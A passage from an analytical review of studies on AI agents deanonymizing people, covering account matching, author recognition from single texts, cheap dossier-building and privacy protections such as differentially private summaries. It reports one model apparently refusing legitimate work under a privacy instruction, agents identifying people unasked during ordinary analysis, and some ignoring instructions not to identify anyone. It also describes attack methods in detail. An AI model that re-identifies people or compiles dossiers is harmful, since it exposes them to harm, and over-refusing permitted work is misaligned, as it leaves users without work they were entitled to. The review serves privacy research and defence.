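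Recall figures at 99% precision are unstable because that threshold allows so few mistakes. Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 45.1% in one analysis but 33.0% in a separate analysis of pool size, at the same precision and with the same number of candidates.

Recall falls slowly as the pool grows. At 90% precision, the full attack found 90% of targets among 10 candidates, 68.3% among 1,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

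recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log10(number of candidates).

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore reduces the share of targets the attack finds by about 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for search alone. If the trend continued, the attack would find 45% of targets among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, but nobody has tested it on pools that large.

The choice of candidates can matter as much as their number. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) had models pick the author of a scientific paper from only five researchers, all working on closely related topics. Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly about 42% of the time and LLaMA3-70B about 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models did better when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. A benchmark that fills its pool with random people can therefore make an attack look stronger than it would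 be among the target's own colleagues.

### Split histories

Few people link their accounts openly, so Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' histories. The harder of two such tests included 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main movie forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. A model reduced each person's posts to two lists of movie titles, estimated ratings and dates, one from the main forum and one from the smaller forums. Using only these lists, the attacker had to match each main-forum list to the same person's other list.

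The attack matched only 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. It had little evidence for matching many users, since 48% had mentioned just one movie in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one shared movie to 23.2% for those with five to nine and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

The other test split 5,000 people's comments by date, leaving a one-year gap between the halves, and placed the later halves among 10,000 candidates. Gemini 3 Pro condensed each half into a list of traits. One invented example describes a pediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons and brews mead. Gemini then chose the best match from the 15 closest lists, and GPT-5-mini ranked all the proposed matches by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament. The attack correctly matched 67.3% of users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision.

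Like facets, the lists of traits are written by a model and leave out the user's own phrasing. The attack still worked, so removing a person's wording does not prevent matching. But each list drew on at least 100 comments by one person, whereas a facet covers only one conversation.

Splitting an account probably makes matching too easy, because the person who wrote both halves was not trying to keep them apart. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness may avoid every subject that appears in the first. The team also kept only people with at least one shared movie, or with at least 200 comments over three years. The year's gap and the restriction to movies make matching harder, since a real attacker could use all the clues in both accounts.

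In all these tests, every target had a match in the pool. To find out what happens when some targets have no match, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 such people to the test that split comments by date. As with membership tests, false alarms about these people outnumber correct matches when real matches are rare.

Lermen and colleagues report that search and reasoning, without the tournament, would still find 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to support this claim. To reach that precision, the attack could name an account for at most one unmatched person in a million, and the test included only 5,000 unmatched people. Even with no false alarms among those 5,000, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

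### Repeating the Netflix attack with agents

The original Netflix attack required experts to design a scoring formula. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the same job from plain-language instructions. They drew three samples of 1,000 users from the data Netflix had released for a contest. For each target, they gave the agent two to eight of that person's ratings, after changing about half of them by one star and moving the dates by up to 21 days. The agent could write and run code but could not search the web.

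The table gives the share of targets matched to the right record. The classical method has a setting for how many days apart two dates can be and still count as a match.

| Known ratings | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

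GPT-5 had a large lead only when the attacker knew two ratings. Ko and colleagues emphasize the comparison between 79.2% and 56.0%, but the fairer comparison is with 60.2%, because the 14-day setting puts the classical method at a disadvantage when some of the true dates had moved by up to 21 days. Claude's results with two ratings varied widely from sample to sample, apparently because it often did not narrow several plausible candidates to one.

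These rates overstate how well agents would do on the full Netflix release, which covered about 480,000 subscribers. Picking one person from that many takes 19 bits of information, compared with 10 bits for one person from 1,000. The known ratings also came from the target's own record, so a match always existed. The experiment supports the claim that agents reduce the expertise an attacker needs more strongly than the claim that they are much more accurate than older methods.

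### Linking people during ordinary analysis

In the tests above, the attacker sets out to find a match. An analyst may have no such aim, but an agent that combines two datasets for her could still identify someone along the way. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to measure this. Each test has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain unusual values that could give that person away. The benchmark varies three things:

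- Cue type: personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds; places and times, such as entries to a restricted area; or a mixture.
- Task framing: an ordinary analysis or an explicit request to find people who appear in both tables.
- Attacker knowledge: in the explicit requests, the user either names nobody or names a specific target.

In one example, the ordinary request is to find out whether customers who write reviews also spend more. One explicit request is to find any customer who appears among the anonymous reviewers, and the other is to find customer CUST-2847 among them. There are 180 tests, with 20 pairs of tables for each of the three cue types and three requests for each pair.

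The table shows how often each model linked the right person and how often it completed the task. The second figure in each cell is the result after Ko and colleagues added a privacy instruction, which told the agent not to match records using shared attributes and to refuse requests to identify individuals.

| Request | Model | Linked the person | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82% → 75% |
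| | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 73% → 63% |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 85% → 79% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 98% → 82% |
| Find a named target | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 77% → 60% |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

Claude linked the person in 77% of ordinary analyses without being asked. GPT-5 did so in only 13% and still completed 87% of the tasks, so the work did not usually require identifying anyone. Accidental linkage is more likely in InferLink than in most real data because the tables are tiny and the one overlap is distinctive. Asking whether reviewers spend more also encourages the agent to match reviewers to buyers. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models and requests, but the 77% is not an estimate of how often an agent at a real company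 would identify somebody.

The effect of cue type depended on the model. When the user named a target, GPT-5 found that person in 95% of tests with habits or mixed cues but in 65% of tests with places and times. Most of the difference came from refusals, which rose to 25% for places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that such requests look more like surveillance.

The privacy instruction prevented most linkage but reduced completion of ordinary analyses by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user asked for a named person, Claude's completion rate fell much further, from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's rate fell by only 5 points on the same requests, and it linked almost nobody, so Claude seems to have refused legitimate parts of the work as well. Ko and colleagues measured only task completion, not the quality of the results, so the instruction could have reduced the agents' usefulness by more than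 these figures show. Still, a company whose agents read private records may accept losing one ordinary analysis in ten or twenty.

### Simulated interviews with real people

InferLink uses neat tables about invented people. Interviews are messier, and researchers rarely know who gave an anonymous one. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, therefore simulated interviews with 822 real people. All had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. It described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed any remaining direct identifiers. Thirty people who judged a mixture of these and real interviews could not tell them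 apart (49.3% accuracy).

Wen and Li tested nine models in 15 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning and with or without web search. The agents could make up to ten searches per interview, and the team blocked results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations used Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and named the right person for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash and run them without a provider's safeguards.

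An agent could suggest several people, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of the suggested names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the agent had marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct, and Kimi K3 still covered about 39% of the interviews. The scoring also accepted similar names, and would count "Michael Scott" as "Michael Smith". This probably added few false successes, because an agent that picks the wrong person will usually give a very different name.

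The people in the sample are much easier to find than most. Many are journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors, and all of them had publicly identified themselves. On average, the configurations identified 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many others. GPT-5.4-mini was also instructed to include as many of the collected facts as it could while keeping the conversation natural, which real interviewees don't try to do. Wen and Li found likely matches for only 3.4% of 1,250 real interviews, although they used a smaller model for most of that work. They warn against treating the results as an estimate for the general population.

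### What models already know about people

Three models named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, so they must have learned about these people in training. When Kimi K3 had search, it often searched for the right name first. Blocking web search would therefore stop only some of these attacks. For less famous people, the main obstacle is finding the right page. Once the target's name appeared in the search results, the agents answered correctly 91.2% of the time.

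Newer models can recognize some people from their writing alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no list of candidate authors, tools or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

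The Hacker News and Reddit results may also partly reflect memorization, since both sites are probably in the training data. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning improved their attack, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results. They used models from 2025, and an attacker with the best models of late 2026 would probably do better against people who have written a lot online. The gain may be small for other people, since Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of.

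### Protections for the simulated interviews

Wen and Li tested protections on 143 of the interviews. They chose only interviews in which at least one configuration had already found the person, so the success rates are much higher than in the full set. The table shows how much of the text each protection changed and how often the attack still succeeded.

| Protection | Characters changed | Average of 12 configurations | Kimi K3 |
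|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask named entities and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Paraphrase identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Remove identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Tell the agent not to identify anyone | None | 21.6% | 7.0% |

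Masking did little because a job, a project and a period of time can identify somebody without a name. Wen and Li trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to find passages with such details, using records of successful attacks that included the agents' searches. Removing the passages it marked cut the average success rate by more than half, but Kimi K3 still identified most of the people.

False details worked about as well on average, although some agents noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details also make the interview less useful for research, and they could lead an attacker to an innocent person who fits the altered description.

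The privacy instruction had the largest average effect, but its effect varied widely between models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra with high reasoning effort named nobody correctly, while GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning still named 58.0% of the people, compared with 61.5% without the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. When agents withheld a name, it had already appeared in their search results in 37% of cases, and they still described the person in some detail in 58%. One agent withheld a researcher's name but gave the field, two institutions and an unusual job title, which would be enough for someone else to look the person up. A company can add such an instruction to its own agents, as in InferLink, but an attacker who runs an open model can leave it out.

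## Tests on real anonymous texts and on volunteers

Many of the people in the benchmarks above had made their identities public. To learn how well agents can identify people who expected to stay anonymous, researchers have to test the agents on texts that such people wrote. However, researchers usually can't verify the names the agents find.

### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts, with some details redacted, of 1,250 interviews in which a model asked professionals how they use AI. The 125 scientists are especially at risk of being identified, because the model asked each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and research projects often end in a public paper.

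Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists' transcripts that seemed to discuss published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publication each one discussed, rated its confidence in every candidate on a five-point scale, and gave reasons for and against. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Seven transcripts produced a match with the top rating. Li compared them with the publications and accepted six, in which details such as the methods, results, timeline and team composition agreed. Li did not count the seventh, for which the agent had found similar work by much the same authors. The paper itself was probably still under review. If it has since come out, the transcript is now easier to identify than when Anthropic released it.

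Each of the six successes was a match to a publication, which does not always identify one person. A thesis has one author, so it identifies the interviewee, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. A remark about who supervised whom may narrow them down.

Lermen and colleagues applied the method they had used on Hacker News users to the same transcripts. They tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about past research, giving the agent a model-written profile of each. The agent named 11 people and refused or abstained on the other 22. For two of the 11, the team noticed that the transcript contradicted the named academic's public profile, which leaves nine apparent successes and an estimated precision of 82%. Li found six people in a smaller set of transcripts, so the success rates are similar, at 25% for Li and 27% for Lermen and colleagues.

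Neither team had confirmed identities to check against, so both had to judge the matches themselves. Because an agent looks for the candidate that best fits the transcript, a good fit is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the topic of an interview fits one paper in ten million, and 100 million papers are online. About ten papers fit, and the agent may confidently present one of the nine wrong ones. A judge therefore has to check details beyond the topic. If only one paper in a thousand matches the interviewee's account of who did what and when, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the nine wrong papers does.

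Li describes agreement at about this level of detail, so most of the six matches are probably right. The 82% precision is less certain because it is based on only 11 names, and with a sample that small the true precision could be anywhere from about 48% to 98%. Lermen and colleagues also concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either attack. Both results would have been more convincing if a second reader had checked the matches without knowing which candidate the agent preferred.

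Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release and suggested hiding the transcripts, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But people may agree to publish an interview because they expect nobody to recognize them. Some of the scientists criticized colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills in their interviews.

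### Search histories from 2006

In 2006, the internet company AOL released the search histories of hundreds of thousands of users, with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues, whose InferLink benchmark used invented people, also tested an agent on this real data. They took histories that contained more than 200 searches and some hint of location, and had a model remove any in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a résumé. From the rest, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history, inferred a rough profile, and searched the web for someone who matched it.

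Ko and colleagues counted a case only if the agent named a specific person and the team could corroborate the name with public evidence consistent with the searches. Ten cases met both conditions. The team reports a count instead of a success rate because nobody knows how many of these users can be found at all. The count also can't be used to calculate precision, because it leaves out wrong names.

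Public evidence can show that someone fits the searches, but not that this person typed them. A spouse or an assistant might look up the same business, school and town. On the other hand, the searches were about 20 years old when the agent read them, and many web pages that could have confirmed a match had presumably disappeared, so more recent search histories might yield more names.

A correct match links a person's name to everything else in the history, including searches about an illness, a lawsuit or money trouble that may not have helped identify them.

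### Recognizing an author from one text

Researchers can check guesses about who wrote an anonymous peer review against the conference's records, so they do not have to judge what counts as a good match. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. A team member who had been the conference's program co-chair ran these experiments himself, with approval from his university's ethics board, and sent the model providers only the text of each review. Without web access, Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55% of the reviews when the scoring allowed abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and 50% when it required an exact match.

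The reviews and their authors' names were never public, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. It must have recognized the reviewers from their other writing or from what others had written about them. To measure this exposure, Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3, and for none of the reviews by people it had rated 0.

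Fable also identified more active Reddit users more often. It identified the writer of 2% of comments by users who had not posted in that forum during the past year, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% for those with more than 500. More reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the model. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable had rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from about 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to about 40% at the highest.

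Side information makes the attack stronger. ICML publishes a list of 3,672 of its reviewers. When Fable had to choose from this list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Reviewers can opt out of the list, and only 84% of the sampled reviews were written by someone on it, so Fable was right about 90% of the time when the reviewer was listed.

An attacker can also discard the weaker guesses. Only about a quarter of Fable's answers on recent public texts had a confidence of 25% or more, but an attacker who kept only those would get about 22 right names and 3 wrong ones from 100 texts.

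### Whether style survives summarizing

Recognizing an author from a single text threatens insights systems only if the author remains recognizable after a model has reworded the text. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to paraphrase texts, hiding the author's style and keeping the content. The private reviews in the table are a separate set of 398 that six researchers donated.

| Texts | Model that named the author | Original | Paraphrased |
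|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Wording seems to matter a lot for reviews but very little for research papers, whose topic, methods and references remain after paraphrasing. But the private reviews come from only six people, so the large drop may not be typical.

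A facet removes far more information than a paraphrase does, and another experiment, by Desai and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the effect. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named at least one of the paper's authors for 4 papers, and for 18 when given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 26. The tasks differ slightly, and an abstract is in the authors' own words, but most of the identifying information was clearly in details that five keywords leave out.

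Models also have trouble identifying the person behind text that another model wrote. A commercial detector flagged 770 of 1,559 recently published reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the rest. Some reviewers in the flagged group may have used a model for the ideas as well as the wording, which would remove clues that a facet keeps.

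A facet therefore probably does not preserve a user's style, although it can preserve an unusual subject. A cluster description based on 50 facets has no single author to recognize. Verbatim quotations from Anthropic's interviews are riskier, although their short length offers some protection. Fable named the author of 4 of 29 stories shorter than 500 words, compared with 13 of 30 longer than 4,000.

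### Volunteers who read their own dossiers

Volunteers can check claims about themselves that outside judges cannot. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the team obtained ethics approval and the volunteers' informed consent, and profiled about 140 people. Of these, 89 read their whole dossier and rated it. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos, and cost about $100 each.

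The agent knew from the start whom it was investigating. Its results therefore measure the supply of side information, not re-identification.

Three professional investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about the families, relationships and locations of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including AI.

| Who answered | Average score | Average cost |
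|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, at the same score | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, after continuing | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The test had only seven volunteers, so one unusually exposed person could shift the scores noticeably. The investigators also could not make phone calls or visit anyone. Still, the difference in cost is so large that a bigger sample would probably not eliminate it.

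The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, since most people have little idea how long an investigation takes.

On average, the volunteers rated their dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, but 97% found at least one error. A long dossier can be mostly accurate and still contain an error. If it makes 200 separate claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, it has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. The errors ranged from mistaking a pet's social media account for a relative's to falsely accusing a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. A reader who has confirmed a dozen true details may well believe a false one. According to 爱范儿, the participants considered 13% of the false statements they assessed capable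 of causing significant harm.

The true findings also worried some raters. About 27% thought the information in their dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them if it reached the wrong person. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent occasionally found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses, some of it pieced together from technical traces as well as ordinary web pages.

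One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting mild, reversible falsehoods online, such as a wrong birth year. The agent wrote in its dossier that the person seemed to be obscuring the facts on purpose. The only decoy that had any effect was an invented partner, which led the agent to spend an extra 5% of its budget on checking. A test with one volunteer cannot show how well a more determined effort would work.

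Cheap side information matters most when an attacker already has a short list of candidates. If an anonymous record fits 22 nurses in one town, the agent could investigate all of them for about $350, while the investigators would charge more than $6,000. The attacker would still need to list the nurses, and the record would have to contain something to compare with the dossiers. A wrong detail in a dossier could also lead the attacker to rule out the right nurse.

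Some courts have treated the effort of assembling public facts as a protection for privacy, which US law calls practical obscurity. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, because search engines can interfere with privacy by bringing together information that was already public. An agent that does four hours of an investigator's work for $16 weakens that protection further.

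### Who ended up in each study

In the interview and search-history studies, the researchers selected texts for qualities that make an attack work. A rough correction for the interviews is to count matches as a share of all 125 scientists, which gives 5% for Li's six matches and 7% for the nine from Lermen and colleagues. The same correction isn't possible for the 40 search histories, because the team chose them by hand for their distinctive content.

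The conference reviews avoid that problem, since nobody selected them for being promising. But the reviewers are an unusual group, because most have published papers that models learn from. On Reddit, where Desai and colleagues also included occasional users, Fable identified the author of 31% of comments and named 26% of the 860 users at least once. The rate varied greatly by forum, with 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology.

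Who chose to volunteer could have biased the results in either direction. People with a serious secret may be less willing to sign up, while people who already suspect that they are exposed may be more curious. Of those who rated their dossiers, 27% saw a risk of serious harm, but about 50 of the people profiled gave no rating. The share for the whole group would be 17% if none of those 50 would have seen such a risk, and 54% if all of them would have.

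The groups also had different reasons to be careful. Anthropic had advised its interviewees to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous, and reviewers know that the authors they criticize will read their reviews. AOL's users had no audience in mind when they typed their searches, and people who confide in a chatbot are probably most like them in this respect.

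## Trials of protections applied when results are released

A company can limit what its published results reveal about any one person. The table lists its main options, which it can combine.

| Protection | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger minimum groups | Singling out people with an unusual topic | Rare topics disappear |
| Fixed labels instead of free text | Extracting a detail that no label covers, such as an illness | Analysts find only what they thought to look for |
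| Fewer questions per dataset | Reconstruction and membership inference | Some questions go unanswered |
| Noise with a known ε | Any inference that depends on one person's data, if ε is small | Small groups and fine detail are lost |
| Rewriting by a model | Attribute inference and re-identification from one person's text | Useful details go too, and there is no guarantee |

### Group sizes, labels and the number of questions

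In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then looked for them in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters whose conversations contained them. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete anything with the pattern of an email address, a phone number or a planted string. No planted strings appeared in the published summaries after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

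The deletion software was probably responsible for most of the improvement. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings, and if the clusters were the same as before, at least 30 of them had leaked. A minimum cluster size cannot stop the summary of a large cluster from quoting one of its members, and this minimum counted conversations, not users. The planted strings were also easy to delete because their format was known in advance, whereas no pattern would catch a phrase such as "the only vet on the island".

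Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users, which would hide more people with unusual interests but wouldn't stop an attacker from subtracting one large group from another.

Annamalai and colleagues agree that open-ended extraction from OpenAI's system is unlikely, because its fixed labels leave no free text for an attacker to exploit. But they note that the system uses five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, so a rare combination of labels could still identify a conversation. Crossing two lists of 333 labels gives 110,889 combinations, and a million chats would average about nine per combination. A minimum of 100 users per combination would require OpenAI to withhold most of such a table.

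Asking fewer questions weakens both reconstruction and membership inference. In the idealized membership test, for example, publishing 100 averages instead of 400 halves the signal-to-noise ratio. With fewer questions, a publisher that adds noise also needs less noise per answer.

### How Urania writes a summary from noisy counts

Google researchers presented Urania in 2025 as a version of Clio with a mathematical guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe three stages:

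1. Private clustering. Urania groups similar conversations, as Clio does, but adds noise when it places the centers of the clusters, so no single conversation can move them much.
2. Noisy keyword counts. Each conversation gets up to five keywords. For every cluster, Urania counts how many conversations have each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most common keywords.
3. Summary. A language model writes a title and description from the released keywords alone. It never sees a conversation.

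Suppose a cluster about breathing trouble includes the keyword "cough" 120 times, "inhaler" 80 times and "sarcoidosis" once. One conversation can change five counts by 1 each, so with ε = 1 for this stage, the noise needs a scale of 5. Noise of that size barely affects the counts for the two common keywords, but it hides whether anyone mentioned sarcoidosis.

The summary inherits the guarantee because the private data can affect it only through the keywords. If D is the dataset, K a possible list of released keywords and T a possible summary, then

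P(T given D) = Σ P(T given K) × P(K given D),

where the sum runs over all possible lists. Removing one person's conversation leaves P(T given K) unchanged, since the model sees only K. It changes each P(K given D) by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole sum changes by at most the same factor. Statisticians call this property post-processing. It also covers anything that happens later, including an agent that reads the summary and searches the web for clues.

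The design also blocks the method CLIOPATRA used on Clio. A planted chat may corrupt the choice of its own keywords, but the model that writes the summary receives neither the planted chats nor the target's.

Knop and Liu overstate the guarantee when they write that it makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. With a large ε, the noise can be too small to hide a keyword that only one person used. A reasonable amount of noise also would not hide a keyword that most members of a small group had used.

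### What the noise costs

Urania's developers compared it with a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the share of topics in the copy's summaries that also appeared in Urania's, and had a language model choose between the two systems' summaries. The ε totals in the table include 1 for checking cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the list of possible keywords.

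| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered | Model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | None | 91% | Not tested |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

At its strictest setting, a total ε of 5, Urania missed more than 90% of topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. An ε of 5 is still a weak privacy guarantee. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed only about a tenth of the clusters but more than a third of the topics covered, so some topics probably disappear much sooner than others.

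The preference for Urania's summaries is weak evidence that they are good. When the model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user had asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The copy of Clio put the question under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

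Urania does better on larger datasets. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, ran it on 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. This produced about 800 clusters, some with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". The noise in a count does not grow with the number of conversations, so it matters much less in clusters that average about 2,500.

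The protection still limited the research. Noise prevented precise comparisons of how people word their requests for different purposes. Nobody could check the model's labels against the prompts, and the data did not show whether a user came back with another request. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat their results as directional.

### Attacks on Urania

The developers tested Urania with a simple form of membership inference. They did 200 runs on 100 synthetic conversations, and included one conversation about health in half of the runs. Their attacker looked for the summary most similar to that conversation and treated a close match as a sign that the conversation was in the data. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the copy of Clio, where random guessing would score 0.5.

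Knop and Liu take the gap between the two systems as evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but it could easily be due to chance, since an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 200 runs. The attack barely worked on the unprotected system, so the test is weak evidence about the protected one. The total ε in this test was 21, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.3 billion.

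Annamalai and colleagues used a stronger attack. They ran CLIOPATRA against Urania with the possible diseases as the keyword list, which is a worst case for the patients. The table shows the attack's precision when the attacker may abstain.

| Models in the pipeline | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 35% | 58% | 100% |
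| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

Precision fell because Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. The target's disease has a count of 1 and the other 46 diseases have a count of 0, but each count gets its own noise. If, for illustration, the noise has a scale of 0.5, each absent disease has about a 7% chance of ending up with a count above 1, and on average about three of the 46 do. Halving the scale lowers that average to 0.4, which fits the sharp rise in precision at ε = 50.

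An attacker can therefore be much less sure of a summary from Urania at ε = 25 than of one from Clio. However, this is an empirical result about one attack, and the formal guarantee explains almost none of it. At ε = 25, the guarantee allows a release to multiply an attacker's odds by up to e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the target has lung cancer could become virtually certain within that limit, so the guarantee does not rule out a better attack. Annamalai and colleagues say that such values would probably offer inadequate protection in the worst case. They chose them for comparison with Clio's model-based privacy check, which had caught none of the leaks.

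A small ε would limit what any attack could achieve. At ε = 1, someone who could guess the illness with 22% confidence from age, gender and one symptom could reach at most 43%, except for the tiny probability δ that Urania allows for exceeding the limit.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

That limit of 43% assumes the patient had only one conversation. Urania's guarantee applies to datasets that differ in one conversation, so if he described his illness in ten, ε for him is ten times as large. To protect each user rather than each conversation, a company has to cap how much each person can add to the counts, then add enough noise to hide everything that person contributed.

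Google adds noise to its counts of topics in transcripts from Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. A small model sorts transcripts from consenting users into topics inside a sealed part of a server's processor, where Google cannot read them (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Only the noisy totals leave the sealed part, with ε = 1 for each user in the published example. Even a question designed to single somebody out should fail, because the system adds the noise after the model answers. The developers get a chart of topics, which tells them much less than written descriptions would.

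The image study used a much smaller ε of at most 0.04, but this limit applied to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the combined ε could reach 4, which would allow that person's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 55.

Random sampling helps to explain how ε could be so small. If a study includes each conversation with probability q and then applies a method with a given ε, the limit for a conversation becomes

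ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For example, a method with ε = 1.6 has an ε′ of about 0.04 when applied to a 1% sample. The results can reveal little about a conversation that the study probably never used, as long as the attacker does not know whether it was in the sample.

### SHIP and questions chosen in advance

Urania puts each conversation in one cluster, so its output cannot show which medical tests go with which symptoms. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed mainly at Google, for analysts who know their questions beforehand. A model works out which attributes the questions require, such as symptom and test. For each attribute, another model proposes categories from the conversations, and SHIP keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A model then uses only general knowledge to add categories that seem to be missing. The process repeats within each category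 to produce finer ones.

Finally, SHIP takes noisy counts of combinations of categories and generates a table of artificial records that roughly matches them. A row reading "Norway, bankruptcy, high frustration" would not be a copy of Kari's conversation and could appear even if no such conversation existed.

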